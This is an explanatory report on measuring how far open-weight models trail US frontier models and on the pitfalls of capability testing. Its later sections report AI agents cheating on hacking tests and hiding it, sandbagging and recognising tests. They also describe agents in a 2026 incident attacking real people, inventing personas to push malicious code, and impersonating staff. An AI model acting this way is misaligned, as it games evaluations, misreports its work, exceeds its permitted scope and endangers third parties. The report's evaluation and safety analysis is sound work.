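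DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400)), so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. To convert the gap into a time lag, CAISI looked for when American models had been as capable as V4. The closest match was GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

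On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as capable as American models that were only two months old. The table shows why the choice of benchmarks mattered so much.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
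| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |

V4 is nearly level on the first two, where every model scores at least 90%, which leaves little room for a gap. It falls well behind on the last three. One explanation is that developers tune their models to well-known tests, perhaps by training on similar questions, and the models then do worse on questions they have not seen. ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench keep all or most of their questions private, which fits this explanation. But the hacking puzzles are public, so V4 is probably also weaker at hard tasks.

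Both sides had some freedom in choosing tests. DeepSeek could select benchmarks that suited it, and CAISI built PortBench, which outsiders cannot inspect. The abstract puzzles came from the ARC Prize Foundation, which is independent of both governments, and the results on them show much the same gap.

CAISI gives a margin of error of 28 points for V4's score. American models had gained about 460 points in eight months, or 58 a month, so the margin equals only about half a month of progress. Changing the benchmarks changed the estimated lag by six months. A reader who sees only the margin of error will think the lag is known far more precisely than it is.

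The method also rates each model's ability with a single number, as if a model that is better at one subject were better at all of them. V4 matched Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, in mathematics but trailed it by 14 to 17 percentage points on the last three tests. "Eight months behind" is an average over five domains, each weighted equally.

### AISI's estimate for hacking skills

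The figure of 4 to 7 months for open-weight models comes from a simpler method in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). AISI matched an open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their releases. It tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

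The next table sets AISI's results beside CAISI's for the same two Chinese models.

| Model | Test | Closest American model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Developer's own selection | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | About 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, network attack | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
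| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two institutes agree closely about GLM-5.2's cyber skills, although they used different tasks. AISI's headline range fits that model well but overstates the skills of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse on the network attack than a seven-month-old model that was not itself at the frontier.

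The lags are larger on the long attack than on the short tasks. In his AI research newsletter, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took this as a sign that open models look strong on the surface but cope less well with unfamiliar situations (*Import AI 465*, Clark, 2026). AISI was more careful, because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks and could not tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

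The evidence suggests that the gap has narrowed since 2025, but it is limited. The earlier estimate of 6 to 10 months comes from unpublished internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, and the new estimate comes from two models. The ranges overlap between six and seven months. GLM-5.2 had matched American models released before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. So AISI's estimate could not show how long open models would take to repeat that jump.

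Price also complicates the comparison. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. On equal budgets in dollars, DeepSeek V4 Pro could have made about 70 attempts for each one by Opus.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 through its own online service and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI assessed the model without waiting for the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, found the model "significantly below" the most recent American models in hacking.

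The main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model receives a faulty version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Testers score it on a series of milestones, from making the program crash to running any code the attacker likes. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 reached 32.2% of the milestones and GLM-5.2 reached 24.4%, while leading American models averaged 76.2%.

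Kimi K3's score of 32.2% counts milestones reached, not complete attacks built. It did not reach the most serious milestone, running arbitrary code, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models reached it in 20 on average. A model with a true success rate of 7% would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty, so the result rules out a high success rate but not an occasional success.

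The institutes also ran the simulated network attack from AISI's earlier study. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest closed models had done so in six or seven out of ten. One success in ten gives only a rough estimate of the model's success rate, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time would do no better in about 15% of such tests. The simulated network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

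UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 was preliminary because they had been able to test so little. They said they ran only selected tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. For GLM-5.2, by contrast, CAISI had downloaded the weights and run the model on servers it controlled. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores drew on more tasks and more types of skill. The assessment covered only hacking, so it could not confirm or refute Moonshot's claims about coding or general reasoning. The testers switched off the external safeguards that ordinary customers get with the American models, to measure the most those models could do.

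The choice of American models mattered at least as much. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8. The American average of 76.2% in the later report must therefore include newer and stronger models, which Shen notes the institutes did not name. Kimi K3 was 44 points behind that average but only about 8 behind GPT-5.5, which was released three months before it. The comparison across the two reports is rough, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the first and 24.4% in the second. But the smaller gap would have been more useful to an official who wanted to know whether Kimi K3 was close to a model already on general sale.

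### Six months behind, or three, or ten

The joint assessment gave no estimate of the lag in months. But Chris McGuire, an analyst quoted in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, said it had concluded that Kimi K3 was probably "closer to six months behind" in cyber skills. A rough calculation shows where such a number could come from and how fragile it is.

A score of 32.2% means odds of about 0.47 to 1, and 76.2% means odds of 3.2 to 1. The ratio is 6.7, which equals about 330 points on CAISI's scale (400 × log₁₀ 6.7). If G is the gap in points and r the number of points that the frontier gains each month, the lag is roughly

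L = G / r.

The table shows this calculation for three measures of the American pace, using CAISI's scores from the DeepSeek V4 evaluation and assuming that GPT-5 scored the same as V4.

| Period | Points gained | Points per month | Lag for a gap of 330 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to February 2026 | 200 | 33 | 10 months |
| February to April 2026 | 260 | 130 | 2.5 months |
| August 2025 to April 2026 | 460 | 58 | 6 months |

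McGuire's figure of six months fits the average pace, but the same gap could also mean less than three months or as many as ten. None of these three answers deserves much trust, because the scores cover five subjects, not just hacking, and milestones differ in difficulty.

The formula also explains how a rival can fall further behind in points while catching up in months. If the frontier gains 30 points a month, a rival eight months behind trails by 240 points. If the pace doubles to 60 and the lag shrinks to five months, the rival trails by 300. A minister can then truthfully say that the gap in ability has widened, and a critic can truthfully say that the rival now needs less time to close it. The lag in months matters more to someone who has to repair software before attackers get a new skill, while the gap in points matters more to a buyer choosing a model today.

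The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a closed model first matched an open model's score on a general index. A later model from Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed and no better open model had replaced it. By the same measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, about half of McGuire's estimate for hacking.

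Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the gap between open models and the leading ones moves in cycles. A leading laboratory finds a new method and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and copy it. By their count, open models have caught up in half the time in each new era compared with the one before. The count covers only three eras, and the choice of benchmarks for each was partly subjective. But if the pattern is real, a rival will appear far behind in an assessment made just after a jump and nearly level in one made just before the next.

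### How officials in Washington used the result

Before the institutes had published anything, David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called Kimi K3 "concerning" because it had ranked first in a public ranking of models for web programming. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he used the result to argue that the United States could lose its lead if it regulated AI. The same day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that China had shown it could close the gap quickly, though newer American models might soon reopen it.

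The joint assessment did not refute this, since a ranking for web programming and a test of hacking measure different skills, but it gave officials another result to cite. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, maintained that the United States still led, as the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026) noted while arguing that China was catching up fast. The White House attributed Kimi K3's strength to banned American chips and to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) described an administration that wanted to protect open models while taking a hard line on China. Officials could therefore use a low score to support the claim of American leadership and a high one to support the charge of copying.

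Members of Congress drew on a different part of the assessment, the institutes' finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Representative Ro Khanna cited the findings on safeguards in an August letter to the Commerce Department and put Chinese models "potentially only 3-6 months behind" (Khanna, 2026).

By November the argument had moved on to a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China wrote in a joint report that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. The report relied partly on *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic employees compared GLM-5.3 with their company's Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with free Chinese ones, though CAISI also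 rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

Mythos Preview dates from April 2026 and GLM-5.3 from mid-August, which suggests a lag of about four months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks to estimate a lag of 6 to 7 months for the same Chinese model. By that estimate, the assumption the committees rejected was still roughly right, at least as an average over many tasks. Even if the committees' number was not justified, their warning might be, because a single dangerous skill can arrive sooner than the average.

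## Testing a frontier model without underrating or overrating it

Every estimate of how far one model trails another starts with test scores, and testers can get those wrong in both directions. In the early decades of AI, the usual error was to rate a system too highly, because its builders chose the inputs, as they did for the Georgetown–IBM demonstration of 1954, and visitors saw only the cases that worked. An outside tester today is more likely to rate a model too low, because the score depends on the tools, instructions and computing time the tester supplies, often in a hurry and with less knowledge of the model than its developer has. AISI acknowledges in the appendix to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a survey of two years of testing published in December 2025, that it may underestimate the upper limit of what models can do.

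Testers can also overrate a model. It may have seen the questions in training or reached the answers in a way the rules forbid. Underrating and overrating can affect the same test, so adding a few points to every score would not correct them.

### From a threat model to tasks

The procedure in AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) begins with a threat model, a description of who might use an AI system to cause harm and by what steps. If the concern is an inexperienced criminal breaking into a small company's network, testers should write prompts as that person would, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations with inexperienced users. A professional hacker's prompts would probably raise the score, but the score would then measure the danger from professionals.

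The threat model also determines how widely to test. AISI found that a model's performance can differ greatly between areas of hacking, so a poor result in one area is weak evidence that the model will do poorly in others. When testers use a harmless substitute for the real task, they work with specialists to check that success on the substitute would carry over to the real task.

Most hacking tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. A program can score the result because the string is either right or wrong. A cyber range is a larger version in which the model must work through a simulated network in many steps. For chemistry and biology, AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each.

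Keeping questions private protects against contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the test. If a model can solve 40% of new tasks but has memorised the answers to 15 of a test's 100 questions, it will score about 49 (15 + 0.4 × 85). An evaluator could not tell from the score alone that memorisation had added nine points.

A full investigation takes longer than most developers will wait before a release, so AISI planned its tests in three tiers.

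| Tier | When to use it | Methods | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Light | First look at a model | Automated questions and tasks | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| 2. Standard | Tier 1 suggests a relevant advance on earlier models | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attack methods, some expert probing | One to two weeks |
| 3. Elevated | A large jump in ability, or a worrying result in tier 2 | Full expert probing, sometimes an uplift trial with volunteers | Several weeks |

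The plan's weak point is that testers use the light tests to decide whether to run the thorough ones, but the light tests are the most likely to miss an ability because they involve the least effort on elicitation. AISI called it an open question how often this would happen. An institute could find out by sending a few randomly chosen models to the third tier, regardless of their first-tier scores.

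### Access to the model

AISI tests closed models through the developers' servers, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from those the public gets. Developers also let AISI switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. But AISI often cannot fine-tune a model (train it further on a chosen task). A well-funded attacker could fine-tune an open-weight model, so tests without fine-tuning may understate what that attacker could do.

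Access can also stop for political reasons. The Trump administration asked American developers not to give AISI new models before release, then reversed the request in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the *Telegraph*.

Even with good access, testers may examine a different version from the one on sale, because developers keep changing a model before and after its release. When testers give a verdict, they therefore need to state which version they tested and which safeguards were on.

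### Elicitation in practice

Testers write better prompts, adjust the model's settings, fine-tune it where they can, and bypass its safeguards. They also build a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it use tools, manage files and try again after an error.

Safeguards can lead testers to underrate a model because a refusal can look like inability. AISI found a jailbreak for every system it had tested, and each worked across many kinds of malicious request. Finding one took an expert ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released within six months of the first. A tester who had only a few hours might have recorded the second model as unable to answer questions that it had merely refused.

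The trends report also measures the effect of a better scaffold. AISI staff spent two weeks improving one for hacking tasks, changing the model's instructions, its tools and the way it handled long jobs. The same model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed, so the same budget would allow seven or eight attempts instead of one.

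Part of the 10-point gain may not reflect real ability. Elicitation can overstate ability if testers tune a scaffold on the same tasks they later use for scoring. AISI's stated rule is to keep the two sets of tasks separate. However, the text of the trends report says the gain was on the development set, which is meant for tuning, while the chart caption says staff tuned the scaffold on separate tasks.

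Computing time matters as much as the scaffold. Most evaluators stop a model after a fixed number of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues varied this limit for up to 12 frontier models on seven difficult benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. They warn that a low score at a single tight limit may reflect the test's set-up rather than the model's ability. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, more computing time raised success rates by up to 25%, with the largest gains in hacking and software tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on work with the security firm Irregular, similarly concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can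 do in hacking tasks.

A fixed limit also makes progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of extra computing time, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out. If, for example, an old model solves 30% of tasks under the limit and 32% without it, while a new one solves 40% and 50%, the measured improvement is 10 points and the real one is 18. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. That estimate was for an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. With a higher limit, the doubling time might well have been shorter.

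METR (2026) offers a sensible rule for what to publish. If a model's score barely rises with spending, a single number is enough, provided the testers spent a reasonable amount. If the score keeps rising, the measure has to take spending into account, for example by plotting the score against the budget so that readers can find the score at the budget of the attacker in the threat model. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, this suggests that the model could have scored higher with more spending.

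### What repeated attempts can show

Testers usually run each task several times, because a model may fail once and succeed the next time. As with Kimi K3's 41 failures to run arbitrary code, an unbroken run of failures still leaves room for an occasional success. Suppose that a model makes 50 independent attempts at breaking into a simulated network and fails in all of them. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

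(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

The upper limit on the success rate is therefore almost 6%. AISI normally repeats each task 10 times in its trends report, and ten failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. A tester would need 299 failures and no successes to bring the limit below 1%.

An attacker can also repeat attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

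1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The two calculations are more worrying together. A tester who sees 50 failures in a row cannot rule out a success rate of 5.8%, and an attacker with that rate would have about a 70% chance of breaking in at least once in 20 attempts.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent. This is often wrong, because a model that lacks the knowledge to break into a particular network will lack it on every attempt. The table shows three situations in which the average chance of success per attempt is 5%, but repetition has very different effects.

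| How the chance varies between networks | One attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts on the same network |
|---|---|---|
| 5% on every network | 5% | 64% |
| 10% on half of them, zero on the rest | 5% | 44% |
| Certain success on one in 20, zero on the rest | 5% | 5% |

An attacker who can choose among many networks gets some of the benefit back. In the third situation, trying 20 different networks once each brings the chance back to 64%.

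Fifty failures are also less reassuring if the attempts are not independent. If the tester ran five attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model always does the same thing on a given task, there are only ten separate results, and the limit rises from 6% to 26%. If all 50 attempts failed because the model lacked a tool, the calculation does not apply to an attacker who has that tool.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who reads the record of a failed attempt and corrects the model's mistake will do better on the next one, so the chance of success over 20 attempts may exceed 64%.

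### Scores and graders

AISI publishes two kinds of success rate, which readers can easily confuse. The trends report gives the average over all attempts. For pre-release tests, AISI mainly reports pass@k, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with an independent 5% chance of solving each task on every attempt would, on average, score 5% on the first measure and 40% on the second with ten attempts. Pass@k is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve, while the average is a better guide for someone who needs the model to work the first time.

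AISI calculates the margin of error from the differences between tasks, because ten attempts at one task provide little evidence about performance on others. If a model always solves 25 of 50 tasks and never solves the other 25, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. Reducing it would require more tasks, since running each of the same 50 a thousand times would leave it unchanged.

To grade open-ended answers, AISI has specialists list what a correct answer must contain, has a language model grade answers against that list, and checks the model's marks against those of human experts. For laboratory protocols, which are written instructions for an experiment, scores go up to 10, and a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. AISI also had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory, which is the strongest check on an automated grader but is too slow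 and expensive to do for every answer.

Testers read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, because a score does not show how the model got its result. Two models with the same pass rate may differ in how often they do damage or misreport their progress, and a fault in the testing software may have caused some of the failures. AISI's transcripts also contained a good deal of cheating.

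### Cheating on hacking tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit. All five models attempted to cheat, though nobody had told them to. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers other than the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. A second language model read every transcript and marked the violations. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs for each model.

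| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Approximate number out of 475 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

These are minimum figures, because the monitoring model may have missed some cases. The gap of just over one percentage point between the two Claude models is too small to mean much. AISI saw no clear relation between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and suspects that the details of training matter more.

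Suppose a model finds the flag in 285 of 475 runs, or 60%, and attempts to cheat in 60 of the 475. If every attempt worked and nobody noticed, the model solved only 225 tasks honestly, or 47%. If none worked, 60% is right, or even a little low, since the model wasted effort on shortcuts. Even if evaluators exclude those 60 runs, the score still depends on whether the cheating worked. It becomes 54% in the first case and 69% in the second. And if models cheat mostly on tasks they find hard, the remaining runs are easier than the original set.

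To deal with cheating by models, AISI has staff read transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results, but the checking takes time. Cheating was also a significant problem in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Hamin and Edelman discuss the issue in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for CAISI.

Asking models whether they cheated is not a reliable way to find out. Their answers did not consistently disclose the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either, and some models went ahead with an action after considering whether it would be cheating.

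Some forms of cheating are evidence of ability. A model that breaks into the computer running the test has shown real hacking skill, though not the skill the task measures, and a criminal would have no reason to respect the rules. Testers should report such break-ins separately and not simply count them as failures. Finding the answer in a published solution, however, shows nothing about how the model would do against an unfamiliar network.

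### Models that recognise a test

A model could also distort its score by doing worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to, including open-weight models several generations behind the frontier. AISI also ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from past tests to look for sandbagging without such instructions. The monitor found no model reasoning about underperforming on purpose, though in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently.

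The calculation for 50 failures also applies to the monitor, which found no sandbagging in 2,700 runs. If the monitor catches every case, sandbagging probably occurs in no more than about 0.1% of runs. If it catches only one case in ten, the limit is about 1%. AISI could not say how often the monitor would miss a case. It later found that models often leave cheating out of their written reasoning, which suggests that a search of that reasoning could miss sandbagging too.

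Deliberate mistakes are hardest to detect on difficult tasks, where detection matters most. Honest mistakes are more common on these tasks, and a monitor that reads only the model's output struggles to tell the two apart. For small models, AISI did better by examining the model's internal activity, but this method also became less accurate when AISI tested a larger model on a complex task.

Models can also learn a lot about the environment they are being tested in. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name, a human operator's identity and a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite countermeasures. This does not show that the agent changed its behaviour, but testers can no longer assume that a capable model will mistake a test for ordinary use.

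### Human baselines

Before collecting human scores, AISI has to decide how expert the participants should be, how much time they get, whether they can use the internet, and whether they have a reason to try hard.

In the trends report, experts answered 38% of the biology questions and 48% of the chemistry questions correctly. AISI says models now exceed the expert baseline by up to 60%. For biology, that is a score of about 61% (38 × 1.6), so the best model still got more than a third of the questions wrong. Some of the experts qualified through professional experience, such as four years in biosecurity policy, rather than a doctorate. They might well know less about laboratory technique than a working biologist, which would make the baseline easier to beat.

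The baseline for hacking is less reliable because specialists estimated how much experience each task would require and how long an expert would take, and AISI did not time people doing the tasks. AISI reports that the best models completed 50% of apprentice-level tasks on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and that in 2025 it tested the first model to complete any expert-level task. The report defines apprentice level inconsistently, as less than one year of experience in its summary and one to three years in its glossary. The improvement over time is more reliable than the labels because AISI used the same scale for every model.

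Readers can also misinterpret a comparison of people with and without AI if they mistake odds for probabilities. In an AISI study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet (uncertainty range 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, the success rate with AI would be about 34%, or 3.4 times as high. If 40% had succeeded, the rate with AI would be about 76%, less than twice as high.

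METR notes that many human comparisons stop being useful once models get very good. If two models both beat every expert, the expert score cannot show which is more capable. Testers then have to compare models with each other or find harder tasks.

### Reporting a result: the Zero Energy test

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from the institute's hardest cyber range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security than AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The two OpenAI models in the title broke through in every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt.

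Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts. If the runs were independent, this result is compatible at 95% confidence with any true success rate above 78% (0.05^(1/12) = 0.78). Twelve attempts are therefore enough to show that the model is reliable on this network, but they are much weaker evidence about other networks because they all had the same target.

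Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the conditions that a reader of the headline would miss: the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The first two are deliberate choices for a test of maximum ability. The head start is a fault that could have inflated the result, and running the test again without it would show whether it did. A repeat would be inexpensive, since the fastest run took a little over five hours and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

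AISI made the result more useful by publishing the older model's failures along with the successes, because the failures show that the range was not simply easy. In the trends report, by contrast, AISI withheld model names and the details of its most sensitive tasks. There are good security reasons for keeping dangerous tasks secret, but outsiders then cannot repeat the test and have to trust AISI's account of it.

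### The incident of summer 2026

In AISI's study of cheating, a configuration error made one task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. The attempt triggered an alert and did no damage. AISI published this on 21 July 2026. The case turned out to be a warning, because a week later AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving another test.

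AISI's *Incident Report*, released in August, covers 122 runs in which the institute used seven models to compare two cyber ranges. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were off. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused.

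AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July, and no one had been watching the agents as they worked. AISI acknowledged that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented harm.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. This could also distort a capability score, because an agent that benefits from an earlier agent's work has a head start.

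AISI attributes this behavior to the agents trying to complete the task. In some runs, faulty instructions had led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. But the faulty instructions cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents also went beyond what was permitted in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone because it assumed that models with alignment training would not need that instruction. It is still unsure to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

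AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), it announced that it could resume most testing that week after tightening the agents' internet access, starting to monitor tests as they run, and reviewing how it designs the tests and their environments. AISI now sets limits in advance, on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task.

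Other evaluators have had similar trouble. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents in another company's test probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff, but did not reach any private data. AISI has since studied such behaviour in simulation, where it can do no damage. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

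### What a closed test leaves out

AISI had good reason to give the agents internet access, because a human attacker can look up a manual, download a tool or read about a newly discovered flaw. A model in a sealed network has only what it learned in training and what the testers installed. If it fails, it may lack the necessary skill or just a file that anyone with internet access could have quickly downloaded. Testers who cut off access are therefore more likely to underrate the model. They also can't test some parts of a real attack, such as gathering information about a company's staff, unless they simulate them convincingly.

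Testing a model without internet access also has a benefit, because the model cannot look up a published solution to the task. Its score may be lower partly because the test measures its own ability more accurately.

AISI has chosen a middle course by controlling in detail which connections an agent can make. This can preserve much of the realism if the testers know beforehand what an attacker would need. It works less well when a model would have found a tool the testers had not thought of, which is the sort of ability they would most like to discover.

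Testers could measure how much tighter controls lower a model's score by using harmless tasks whose solutions are not online. If a model solved 30 of 50 such tasks with broad access and 20 with the tighter controls, a score of 40% under those controls might correspond to about 60% without them. The correction would be rough, and testers would have to measure it again for each new model, because newer models may make better use of the resources they can access.

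## Moving from a measured capability to a judgment of risk

To decide how worried to be about GPT-6.2 Astra's success against the Zero Energy network, a minister needs to know who would use the model this way, what those people could already do, and how much damage they would cause. The test could not measure any of these. ALPAC and Lighthill mostly avoided this problem because they were assessing promised benefits. Someone assessing a danger has to estimate events that have mostly not happened, and the events that would settle the question are ones they hope to prevent.

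### From a skill to an expected harm

Suppose that N people a year would attempt a certain crime with a model's help, and that a share g of them get past its safeguards. Their chance of success is s₀ with the means they already have and s₁ with the model, and each success does harm H. The model then adds an expected harm of

R = N × g × (s₁ − s₀) × H.

A capability evaluation provides evidence about s₁ and little else. The table starts with 200 people, safeguards that stop 80% of them, and a success rate that rises from 1% to 4%. It then changes one of these assumptions at a time.

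| Assumption | Extra successful crimes a year |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.2 |
| The safeguards stop nobody | 6 |
| People could already succeed 3% of the time | 0.4 |
| The model also tempts 300 people who would not otherwise have tried | 3.6 |
| Defenders repair the commonest flaws, so success with the model is only 2% | 0.4 |

The model's measured ability is the same in the first four rows. Errors in the estimates also multiply, so an assessor who doubles the true values of the number of people, the share who get past the safeguards, the uplift and the harm will overestimate the risk by a factor of sixteen.

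The number of people who would attempt harm is usually a guess by specialists in crime or terrorism. Measuring their success rate without AI requires an uplift trial with a fair control group. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap it had overlooked in one of its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests, and raised an earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. If a filter that stops 80% of attempts is off for eleven months of a year, 93% of the year's attempts get through.

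Average harm is hard to estimate when a few cases cause most of the damage. If 99 break-ins out of 100 cost £10,000 and one costs £100 million, the average is about £1 million. An analyst who studied 50 such break-ins would have a 60% chance of seeing none of the expensive ones, and would then put the average at £10,000.

The formula doesn't fit harm a model does on its own initiative, since there are no criminals to count. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify their list of threats for human misuse if they understand the methods as well as the criminals do. They see no way to justify such a list for autonomous models, because a model may find a route people have overlooked. Testers of autonomy also have to get close to the limit of what the model can do, while testers of misuse need only get as much out of it as an attacker could.

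### The missile-defence software of the 1980s

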